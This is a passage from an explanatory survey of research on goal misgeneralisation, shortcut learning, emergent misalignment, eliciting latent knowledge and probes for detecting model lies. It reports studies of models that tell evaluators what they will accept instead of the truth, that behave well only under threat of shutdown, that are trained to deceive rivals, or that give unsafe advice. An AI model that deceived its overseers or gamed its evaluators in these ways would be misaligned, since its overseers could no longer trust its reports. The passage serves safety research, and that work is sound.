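Shah and colleagues then changed the situation in two ways. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its ability to navigate and got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped the partner for one that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and kept collecting penalties, even though its past rewards were part of its input. It could still navigate, but it used this ability to follow the partner rather than to visit the spheres in the right order. It did far worse than an agent that moves at random, which usually ends up with a reward of about 0 or 1. A competent system with the wrong goal can reach bad outcomes that an incompetent one would seldom produce by accident.

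Nobody had rewarded the agent for visiting a wrong sphere, so the reward was not at fault. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes misspecified rewards from misgeneralised goals by how the unwanted behaviour scores on the training reward. It scores well if the reward is misspecified and badly if the goal has misgeneralised. A developer who can still compute the training reward in the new situation can therefore tell which problem they have.

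When the reward comes from human judgements, it can be hard to tell whether a model learned the wrong goal or the reward itself was wrong. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences, once gave detailed advice when asked about stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected goal misgeneralisation, because if nearly all the fine-tuning questions were harmless, "give an informative answer" fitted the data as well as "give an informative answer unless it would do harm". But OpenAI had told the people who rated the answers to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred the advice on stealing, in which case the reward was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed on such questions, and Shah and colleagues don't settle on an explanation.

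### Covid detectors that recognised the data source

Concepts commonly misgeneralise through *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has little to do with what the developer had in mind. Early in the Covid pandemic, many research groups published neural networks that seemed to detect the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington suspected a shortcut, and the university's computer science school describes how they looked for it (Allen School, 2021).

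They were suspicious because of where the images came from. Covid was new and X-rays of patients who had it were scarce, so developers had often combined two collections, as in Vandenburgh's example. Janizek calls this *worst-case confounding*. Statisticians can correct for a nuisance factor that partly correlates with the label, but not for one that coincides with it perfectly.

DeGrave and colleagues trained several networks in the same way as the published ones. The networks did very well on held-out images from the same source as the training data, but their accuracy fell by half on a second dataset, which stood in for hospitals outside the training data.

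That drop doesn't prove that the networks had learned the wrong concept, because they might have looked for signs of disease in the lungs and failed to find them in images from a different machine, which would be a loss of ability. To check, the researchers made saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the corners of the image, the diaphragm and the small marker that radiographers add to show left and right, sometimes in addition to the lungs and sometimes instead of them.

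A saliency map shows where a classifier is sensitive but not what would change its classification. To find that out, the researchers used generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. These can turn an X-ray into a *counterfactual image*, a version of the same X-ray that looks as if it belonged to the other class. Changes in the lungs indicate a medically relevant difference between the classes, but changes in the lettering or the patient's posture indicate that the classes also differ in ways unrelated to disease. The audit showed that the classifiers relied on text markers and the patient's position, both of which differed between the datasets.

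The researchers then trained networks on the second dataset, whose images all came from one region. These networks also performed worse on outside images, even though data from a single region was usually expected to offer fewer shortcuts. Collecting data from similar places was evidently not enough to remove the problem.

The halved accuracy doesn't show whether the training data were underspecified or the failure was structural, meaning that an image's source predicted its label better than the lungs did.

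A shortcut can also be medically sound. DeGrave gives the example of a model that estimates a patient's age from the X-ray and reports Covid more often in older people, who are more likely to have it. He says this is not wrong in itself, but a doctor would expect the diagnosis to be based on signs of disease in the image. A doctor who had already taken the patient's age into account would unknowingly count it twice.

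In Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave said that researchers usually publish directions for making a model, not the model itself. Training is partly random, so another hospital that followed the directions could get a different model. To account for this, he and his colleagues made small changes to one representative design and audited hundreds of models.

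### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation experimentally in reinforcement learning with neural networks. They adapted simple video games that generate new levels automatically, so that an agent can't succeed by memorising a route. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen. The researchers repeated each experiment with ten random seeds and got the same behaviour every time.

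| Game | Levels in training | Levels in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the far right | Coin in a random place | Ran to the far right and usually ignored the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with shapes | A yellow line in a random place | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
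| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In CoinRun, the agent has to jump over obstacles and avoid enemies to reach the coin, which is the only source of reward. In the test, it still handled the obstacles and enemies well. Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent that can't see the coin runs into it by accident. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than one that couldn't see it, so it had not learned to ignore the coin entirely.

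Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made goal misgeneralisation much rarer, and more randomisation reduced it further. The rewards and the network stayed the same, but the changed levels separated "get the coin" from "go right". A little variety helped less in the maze, where the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large, probably because heading for the corner of a small region still brings the agent close to the cheese, so those levels barely separate "get the cheese" from "go to the corner".

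In the keys game, the goal of opening chests fitted the training data better than the goal of collecting keys. The agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and keys were useful only for that. But keys were scarce in training, so an agent that collected every key it could find and opened chests along the way did well. In the test, half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn substitute goals like this one because those goals are simpler than the intended one or because agents make progress towards them more often.

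### A definition that covers language models

Langosco and colleagues defined goal misgeneralisation for reinforcement learning, and Shah and colleagues gave a definition that applies to any learning system. In the latter, a model is *capable* of a task in some setting if it can do the task well there with a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief fine-tuning. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

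One experiment tested Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion weights, on evaluating expressions such as $j + o - 6$. The prompt contained ten sample dialogues in which the computer asks the user for the value of each letter in turn and then gives the result. Every sample had exactly two unknown letters. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when the user asked for the value of 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer 8 only after the user replied "6". Gopher could do the sum, but its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering, which all ten samples also fitted. Although the prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, this did not outweigh the pattern in the samples.

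Goal misgeneralisation can also be partial. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent gains reward for collecting apples, loses reward when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields to protect itself. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. After it had destroyed all the monsters, it kept collecting shields as well as apples, and so collected fewer apples than it could have. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps had encountered situations without monsters and did not make this mistake.

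Such examples prove that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but not that it is common. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it.

### Questions whose answer is always A

Much of the recent work is on language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran an experiment similar to the CoinRun one, using school mathematics. They turned 1,266 word problems into multiple-choice questions with four options and always put the correct answer at option A. They then trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families by reinforcement learning, with one reward for choosing the correct option and another for using the right format. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same questions with the options shuffled. No reward was given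 in error in either case. They tested the models on 135 new questions with shuffled options.

After training on shuffled options, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights got 82% of the test questions right and chose A 26% of the time. After training with A always correct, it got 31% right and chose A 94% of the time. Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights went from 67% right to 26%, about what guessing would give, and chose A 99% of the time. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly continued to solve the problems. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the Llama model was larger than one of the Qwen models that continued to solve them.

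The accuracy figures don't show whether the models could still do the mathematics. But the models also wrote out their reasoning, which the reward didn't assess, and some of it was right. One question gave the prices of three juice boxes and asked how much more one cost than another. Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights correctly calculated \$11 − \$9 = \$2, which was option D, and then answered A. Mishra and colleagues call this *reasoning-answer decoupling*. It fits Shah and colleagues' definition well, since the model's written reasoning demonstrates the ability, but its choice of answer follows another rule.

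Decoupling appeared in 19% of that model's answers when measured by a simple check for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, and in 66% when a second language model judged the reasoning. The judge also flagged decoupling in 31% of the answers from the smallest Gemma model after training on shuffled options, so its figures for weak models probably include a good deal of error. By either measure, decoupling rose sharply in the Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights.

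The preference for A carried over to other subjects. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology, logic and management, the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% after training on shuffled options. The researchers also asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. Swapping the options showed that the model had learned a rule about position. Someone who had seen only the version with killing as option A might have concluded that it had learned to favour violence.

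Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for 200 more steps with shuffled options. Some recovered almost completely, but others improved on mathematics and kept choosing A too often in other subjects. Two of the three Qwen models with 1.5 billion weights still chose A for about 84% of the non-mathematics questions. A developer who had tested only mathematics could have wrongly concluded that the repair had worked.

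### Narrow training with broad effects

The rule "choose A" is trivial, and a developer who thought of it could remove it by shuffling the options. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found a more troubling kind of transfer. Language models they had fine-tuned to write code with security flaws also behaved badly on questions unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Other researchers have since produced it with bad medical advice and several other kinds of data.

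The training examples in these experiments show bad behaviour, unlike the correctly labelled ones in CoinRun or the answer-position study, but they too fit more than one rule. For example, unsafe answers to medical questions fit both "give unsafe advice about medicine" and "give unsafe advice". Only the second rule would lead a model to give unsafe advice about home repairs.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far the behaviour spreads. They fine-tuned five language models with between 7 and 14 billion weights on unsafe answers about medicine or extreme sports, and varied the amount of data, the length of training and other settings. For each resulting model, they estimated the rate of unsafe answers in the area it had trained on, $p_{\text{in}}$, and in another area, such as cooking or cybersecurity, $p_{\text{out}}$. The two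 rates were related by a formula:

$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It turns a rate of 16% into about −1, 50% into 0, and 84% into about 1. On this scale the models lay close to a straight line for each pair of areas, with slope $\beta$ and intercept $\alpha$. Surprisingly, different model families largely shared the same line. For the medicine-to-home-repairs pair, for instance, a single line accounted for 97% of the variation between models.

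Most training settings moved a model along its line without changing the slope. A lower learning rate or shorter training reduced the spread to other areas, but mainly because the model learned less. The choice of layers did change the slope. Fine-tuning only the last three layers gave a slope of 0.37 from medicine to home repairs, and fine-tuning only the first three gave 0.63. Suppose, as an illustration, that 50% of a model's medical answers and 16% of its answers on home repairs are unsafe. If the rate for medicine rises to 84%, the rate for home repairs rises to about 36% with the steeper slope and about 26% with the flatter one. Mukherjee and colleagues don't yet know why the layers matter. For sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), the choice of layers made no difference, and models became about as sycophantic in other areas as in the one they had trained on.

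A developer who had measured a line like this on other models could use it to predict a new model's rate of unsafe answers on home repairs from its rate on medicine, but the prediction would be rough. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the lines without one of the models and then predicted that model's results, the lines typically accounted for 67% of the variation in unsafe answers and 94% in sycophantic ones. Unsafe advice spread from extreme sports to medicine much less in OLMo-3 than in the other models, with a slope of 0.16 compared with 0.39 to 0.66. Someone also has to measure each pair of areas first, so the method can't predict a model's behaviour in an area that nobody has thought to test.

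The rates also reflect mixed behaviour within individual models. Many of Mukherjee and colleagues' models gave unsafe advice in a new area only some of the time, so it would be misleading to say that they had learned either the narrow rule or the broad one. By contrast, when Qin and colleagues' small grammar models settled on a rule, which not all of them did, they applied it everywhere.

### Whether goals are more than descriptions of behaviour

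Shah and colleagues define a goal as a way of describing what a model's behaviour achieves. The model doesn't have to represent the goal internally or desire anything. One might object that, under this definition, "get the coin" and "go right" described the same behaviour while the coin lay at the far right, so there was no fact about which goal the agent had.

Two descriptions of an agent's goal can both fit its behaviour on every level it has played but predict different behaviour on other levels. The agent's weights already determine what it would do on those levels, whether or not anyone ever builds them. For example, after Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in the CoinRun test, "go right" and "go to the wall at the end" still fitted everything the agent had done. They then built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It reached the wall 114 times and each time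 went through and kept going right, so the second description had been wrong even while it fitted all the agent's observed behaviour.

On a behavioural account, two goals don't differ if they lead to the same behaviour on every possible input. This doesn't matter to a developer, since no outcome would depend on which goal the model had. But two goals may lead to the same behaviour everywhere a developer has looked and different behaviour elsewhere. Shah and colleagues imagine two advanced systems that behave in exactly the same way throughout training. One does the task as intended, while the other has a different goal and behaves well only because its developers would otherwise shut it down. These are still different goals on a behavioural account, because the systems would act differently once the threat of shutdown was gone.

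A critic might also complain that goals defined this way come too cheaply. The agent with the upside-down view got stuck near the top of the map, and one could say that it excelled at the goal of staying near the top of the map. Langosco and colleagues answer this with a formula that compares two kinds of explanation for a path $\tau$ that an agent takes. One kind supposes that the agent is pursuing some objective $R$, and the other that it is following some fixed procedure $d$ without regard to any objective:

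$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$

The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each objective or procedure is before anyone observes the path. Goal misgeneralisation then means that the agent earns little reward in the new setting and that, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. On a small grid, Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that an agent with an objective had produced a given path. It was 0.9999 for a path that led reliably to the place where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for a path from a program that had memorised one route and moved at random everywhere else. The calculation depends on the choice of weights, and they acknowledge that it quickly becomes impossible in larger environments.

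A trained system may also not have a single goal. The training method used an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimate was highest just before the end wall and hardly changed when a coin was in view. The actor learned from these estimates, yet it ran straight past the place where the estimate was highest. "Go right" describes the actor's behaviour well, but not what the critic had learned.

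### Whether anything fixes what the developer intended

Misgeneralisation is a departure from what the developer intended, so the notion presupposes that there was an intention covering the new input. The American philosopher Saul Kripke gave a reason to doubt this in his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Imagine someone who has added many numbers, but never one as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant *quus*, which Kripke defined as follows:

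$x \oplus y = x + y$ if $x$ and $y$ are both less than 57, and $x \oplus y = 5$ otherwise.

If so, 5 is the answer that agrees with their past meaning. All their earlier sums fit both functions. They may have learned a general method, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Their disposition to answer 125 doesn't settle what they meant either, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. We can infer from a disposition what someone would say, but not what they ought to say.

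Goodman asked what entitles people to expect emeralds to stay green, whereas Kripke's sceptic asks whether there is any fact about what a speaker meant. In machine learning, the sceptic's worry is that the developer's intention is as underspecified as the training data, and that nothing makes a model's unexpected answer to a new input wrong.

The maze with shapes shows that a developer's intended goal can be unsettled even without a sceptic to question it. The agent was trained to find a yellow line, then tested with a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem. Langosco and colleagues say that this was a failure if the agent was meant to collect lines. A developer who had never considered whether colour or shape mattered may have had no intention either way.

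One reply to the general argument is that it casts doubt on every use of a rule, so it gives no special reason to doubt developers' intentions. Someone who accepts it must also deny that a calculator is broken when it returns 5 for 68 + 57. Kripke's own solution, which he found in Wittgenstein, was that correctness depends on the agreement of a community that uses the word and corrects those who deviate, rather than on any private fact about the speaker. That is enough for most of the cases here. Any developer would say that a Covid detector should report no Covid for an X-ray of a healthy patient in an unusual posture. Other people who understand the task would agree, and their agreement doesn't depend on what the model did.

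Joe Carlsmith, a writer on AI alignment who works at Anthropic but speaks for himself here, gives the best reply for unfamiliar cases, where people don't agree at once. He accepts that there may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept to a new kind of case. In his example, people who share the same values may extend them differently when deciding whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. But he argues that people can still care how someone extends their concepts, and can prefer a way they recognise as their own, even if they can't state it in advance. In such a case, they want a model to extend the concept in a way they would endorse on reflection.

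The reply makes the intended concept vague in borderline cases and dependent on whose reflection counts, but it lets a developer identify which inputs can serve as evidence. A separating input shows that a model has misgeneralised only if there is a right answer that the developer, or the people who use the concept, would give without first looking at the model's. The coin in the middle of a level meets this condition, but the gem meets it only if the developer has made a decision about gems. Carlsmith notes that where there is no settled answer, a model that isn't working against its users can often just ask.

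He also observes that the answer tends to matter less as cases become stranger, though he makes an exception for manipulation. An advanced system may find ways to influence people that nobody has considered, and whether they count as manipulation could matter a great deal. A developer would need the model to extend the concept of manipulation as people would on reflection, in cases that people may not be able to understand well enough to check.

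## True answers and answers an evaluator would accept

Langosco and colleagues could reduce goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun by moving the coin, because the game rewards the agent for reaching the coin wherever it is. This remedy isn't available if nobody can recognise the right answer on a separating input, which may happen when a model knows more about a subject than its trainers.

Suppose a model learns from human evaluators' verdicts, all of them correct. It may learn to report what it believes is true, or to predict the evaluators' verdict. These policies give the same answers until someone asks a question the evaluators would get wrong. The evaluators would mark the wrong answer to that question as right, so they can't use it to find out which policy the model follows.

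### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with an imaginary AI that protects a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a possible plan of action and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People watch the predicted video and judge whether the diamond looks safe. But some plans may let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video will still look fine. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must have taken the tampering into account, so the developers would like to ask it what is really happening.

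They therefore train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal computations. Its training examples are simple scenarios in which people are confident of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Both answer every training question correctly, but only the direct translator would report a theft that the camera doesn't show.

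*Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training a model to report what it knows about things hidden from the person asking. Christiano and colleagues find it unclear whether training would produce a reporter that gives true answers or a human simulator, which gives the answers a human evaluator would accept. They want a training strategy that works even in the worst case, so the possibility of a human simulator is enough reason for them to look for a better strategy.

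### A reviewer who misses subtle bugs

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a more everyday example, in which a model learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether pieces of code are correct.

| Code | Truth | Engineer's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Works as intended | correct | correct |
| Has an obvious bug | incorrect | incorrect |
| Has a subtle bug | incorrect | correct |

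If the training data contain only the kinds of code in the first two rows, every label is right. A model can get a perfect score either by reporting whether the code is correct or by reporting what the engineer would say. A held-out test can't distinguish these policies, because they differ only on subtle bugs.

Adding code with subtle bugs to the training data would make matters worse, because the engineer would label that code "correct" and the model would then earn more reward by predicting the engineer's labels than by telling the truth. Friedl and colleagues call a model that gives the answer its evaluator would accept an *evaluation simulator*. The term is broader than "human simulator", because the evaluator could also be an automated test or another model.

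Some hidden facts can be observed later. A subtle bug may eventually crash the program, and the developer can then correct the label. Friedl and colleagues mention the planet Neptune, whose position astronomers had inferred before Johann Galle first observed it through a telescope in 1846. Better tools can therefore reduce the problem, but Friedl and colleagues doubt that people will ever be able to observe every fact they want to ask about.

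### Truthfulness and honesty

Friedl and colleagues make the problem exact with *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows run from causes to effects and separate symbols mark facts about the world, an agent's decisions and its reward. An arrow into a decision means that the agent has that information when it decides. In the code example, the model sees the code and gives an answer $D$, the engineer reaches a verdict $E$, and the reward depends on whether $D$ matches $E$. No arrow runs directly from the truth $Y$ to the reward, because the developers can't base a reward on something they can't observe.

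An answer is *truthful* if it is true, that is, if $D = Y$. It is *honest* if it is the agent's own best guess. Write $o$ for what the agent observes and $M^A$ for its model of the world. The answer $y$ is honest if no other answer $\hat{y}$ is more probable by the agent's own lights:

$\Pr_{M^A}(Y = y \mid o) \geq \Pr_{M^A}(Y = \hat{y} \mid o)$ for every $\hat{y}$

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When the linesmen are wrong, the referee's call is honest but untruthful. Another referee falsely believes that the linesmen have taken bribes, ignores their correct report and gets the call wrong. That call is also honest, but the mistake comes from a bad model of the world rather than bad information.

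Developers can't usually read a model's beliefs, so they can't reward honesty directly, but they can reward true answers where they know the truth. Friedl and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.1) that if an agent is capable enough and its observations determine the answer, the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones, so rewarding true answers is equivalent to rewarding honesty. Code seems to meet the condition on observations, since a program and its specification together determine whether the program is correct. The theorem also assumes that the agent's answer doesn't affect anything else the reward depends on. That assumption fails if a confident answer sways the engineer's verdict.

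### What is guaranteed and what is only possible

Even if true answers and honest answers coincide, the reward may fit another goal as well. Let $S$ be the set of training distributions, $U$ the intended reward and $\tilde{U}$ some other reward. Friedl and colleagues define three terms:

- *Goal-environment ambiguity*: on every distribution in $S$, the policies that are best for $U$ are exactly those that are best for $\tilde{U}$.
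- *Substantial divergence*: on some other distribution, every policy that is best for $\tilde{U}$ does very badly by $U$.
- *Goal misgeneralisation*: the agent's policies are best for $U$ throughout $S$, but on new distributions they are best for $\tilde{U}$ and do very badly by $U$.

This definition of goal misgeneralisation is stricter than Shah and colleagues' because it requires the best possible performance, which few real models reach.

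Their Lemma 1 concerns training that may return any agent whose policies are best for $U$ throughout $S$. If $S$ is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde{U}$, such training may return an agent that misgeneralises. The proof uses an agent that pursues $\tilde{U}$ everywhere. Its policies are also best for $U$ on $S$, so training may return it, but elsewhere it performs very badly according to $U$.

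Friedl and colleagues then apply this to evaluators in Theorem 5.1, which covers an evaluator who makes *learnable mistakes* during training. This means that on some training question, given what the agent observes, the best guess about the truth differs from the best guess about the verdict. Suppose the engineer approves a certain kind of bug 60% of the time. The best prediction of the verdict is "correct", so an agent that maximises its reward must give that answer even when it has strong evidence that the code is wrong. If the engineer approves the bug only 40% of the time, and the agent can't tell which times, the best prediction is "incorrect" and the truthful answer still maximises reward.

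So if the mistakes are learnable, every agent that earns the maximum reward must be dishonest. But the proof covers only what the agent does on the training distributions. A model could copy the engineer's one blind spot and tell the truth about everything else.

Theorem 5.2 is the impossibility result. It deals with an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training, and it has four premises:

1. The agent earns its reward by matching the evaluator's best guess.
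2. On every training distribution, the best guess about the verdict is also the best guess about the truth.
3. On at least one distribution outside training, the two differ.
4. For all the developers know, training may return any agent that earns the maximum reward on the training distributions.

The first two premises imply that rewarding truth and rewarding agreement with the evaluator favour the same policies in training. The third implies that these goals diverge outside training. Lemma 1 and the fourth premise then imply that training may return an evaluation simulator, so perfect feedback can't guarantee an honest agent.

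### The premise that training is indifferent

Friedl and colleagues call the fourth premise *indifference*. It requires only that the developers can't rule out any agent with a perfect score, not that training return each one equally often. Much of the argument depends on this premise, because someone who grants that training could return any such agent has nearly granted that it could return an evaluation simulator. The proof adds that perfect labels don't rule out the simulator.

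Real training has an inductive bias, as Qin and colleagues' grammar models showed, so the premise may be false for a given pipeline. A developer who understood this bias well enough could rule out some agents before training. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that the bias favours honesty, because the predictor already represents what is happening and translating that may be the most natural way to answer. But a language model trained on human writing has been trained extensively to predict what people would say, which may favour answers an evaluator would accept.

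The theorem also applies only to training that depends on the agent's behaviour. If developers could see how a model arrives at its answers, they could reject an evaluation simulator even if it had a perfect score. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback during training. A proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* would reward reporters that are sensitive to what is happening in the world. For example, two scenarios might produce identical video, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other, where a hacked camera hides the theft. A direct translator can tell the scenarios apart, while a human simulator must give the same answer in both. The reward could therefore favour the direct translator without anyone labelling the scenarios, but a reporter might also earn it by varying its answers with a hidden fact unrelated to the diamond.

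The "may" in the conclusion means only that at least one bad agent is consistent with the training results. The proof doesn't establish how likely training is to produce such an agent, so the conclusion would be true whether training returned a simulator 99 times in 100 or once in a million. A developer who wants to know the odds has to study the bias of the actual pipeline.

### Predicting an agent whose beliefs are unknown

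Under Friedl and colleagues' argument, a model's goal remains uncertain even if the model understands the world perfectly. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied the converse case, in which observers know the agent's goal but not its model of the world. They assume that the agent picks the action it expects to work best and has learned the true effects of its actions in training.

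In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. In training, A helps 40% of patients and B helps 60%. Blood pressure also matters, and 40% of the patients have it at a certain level. The AI then moves to patients who take a second drug that holds everyone's blood pressure at that level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that fit all the training data but recommend different treatments for the new patients:

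| Patients | A helps | B helps |
|---|---|---|
| In training, by either model | 40% | 60% |
| On the second drug, by one model | 20% | 80% |
| On the second drug, by the other model | 80% | 40% |

An observer who has watched the AI only in training can't tell which model it has learned, and so can't predict its choice.

The data do narrow the possibilities. Of all the patients in training, 40% had the relevant blood pressure and recovered on B, while 20% had it and recovered on A. Nobody knows how the 60% with a different blood pressure would have responded at this one. At worst for B, all of them would recover on A and none on B, which makes A better by 40 percentage points. At best for B, the reverse is true and B is better by 80 points. If only 10% of the patients had had a different blood pressure, this range would be much narrower, and the data might have ruled out one of the treatments.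 Prediction is therefore easier when the new situation resembles a common one in training. Bellot and colleagues prove that the AI's behaviour in training rules out nothing if the AI learns that something about its patients has changed but not how.

They also consider an AI that pursues a substitute for the patient's health. Suppose a healthy patient also counts as healthy under the substitute goal at least 90% of the time. The range of possible preferences then widens, running from preferring A by 64 points to preferring B by 82. With no assumption about how the substitute relates to health, every preference is possible. Behaviour can therefore tell an observer something about an agent with the wrong goal, but only if the observer already knows something about that goal.

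### Looking for the truth inside a model

If behaviour doesn't show whether a model is giving true answers or answers an evaluator would accept, developers might look for the model's estimate of the truth in its *activations*, the numbers its units produce as it processes an input. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict some property of the input, such as whether a statement is true. Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that always ranks false items above true ones scores 0.

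In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. On addition problems, for example, the models learned to accept Bob's sums when the first digit was one too high. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 models. They then trained probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's questions the true answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either.

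Probes on the middle layers usually detected the truth, even when the model gave Bob's wrong answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful contexts. When Mallen and colleagues trained it only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it still recovered 75%. They also built a detector that learned what activations look like on Alice's easy questions and flagged unusual ones. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, despite having no examples of untruthful answers in its training data.

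These results suggest that a probe's bias can favour the truth when the data leave the choice open. But the results depend on the layer. Probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output, and Mallen and colleagues chose a layer using a rule based partly on their finding that middle layers generalised better. The models had also learned to give wrong answers on cue after earlier training that may have taught them the right ones. A model that had learned to predict verdicts from the start might not represent the truth as clearly.

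### Whether truth probes track truth

Levinstein and Herrmann found that early truth probes could fail on simple negations, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, which suggests that the probes had picked up something that only correlated with truth in their training data. In more favourable results from *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical combinations of statements and on short questions and answers. But the researchers caution that their probes may detect a mixture of fact and widely accepted human belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) also warns that a truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than what the model believes.

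*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) introduces a game in which the prompt gives a language model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one. If a probe is trained only on conversations with allies, its training data is completely ambiguous about whether it should detect the secret value or the answer the game calls for, because the two are always equal. They differ in every conversation with a rival.

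Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion weights, to play the game until it deceived rivals every time. A probe trained on ally conversations scored an AUROC of 0.006 for the secret value in rival conversations, but a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The secret value could still be read from the activations, though someone who took the first probe for a truth probe might have concluded that the model had stopped representing the truth. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes that were both perfect on held-out ally conversations scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations.

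The probe that recovered the secret had roughly twice as many training examples, so the improvement may not come entirely from separating the two properties. The prompt also stated the value, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it. A more serious problem for eliciting latent knowledge is that this probe needed correct labels for conversations in which the model lies. In the code example, those would be labels for the subtle bugs.

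von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Most did well when the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character, but in that test the instructions alone gave the answer away. The researchers then placed true and false answers after the same instructions to play the character. They also built three tests that set truth against something that often accompanies it. In one, the false answer was more likely than the true one given the preceding text. In another, the character privately believed the falsehood. In the third, the true answer disobeyed a formatting instruction: asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model answered either "(13)" or "[11]".

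The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the earlier probes and a new one by von Klinski and colleagues.

| What the probe learned from | Same character | Likelihood | Private belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts stated under honest or dishonest instructions | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
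| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Statements, plus questions with orders to answer falsely | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

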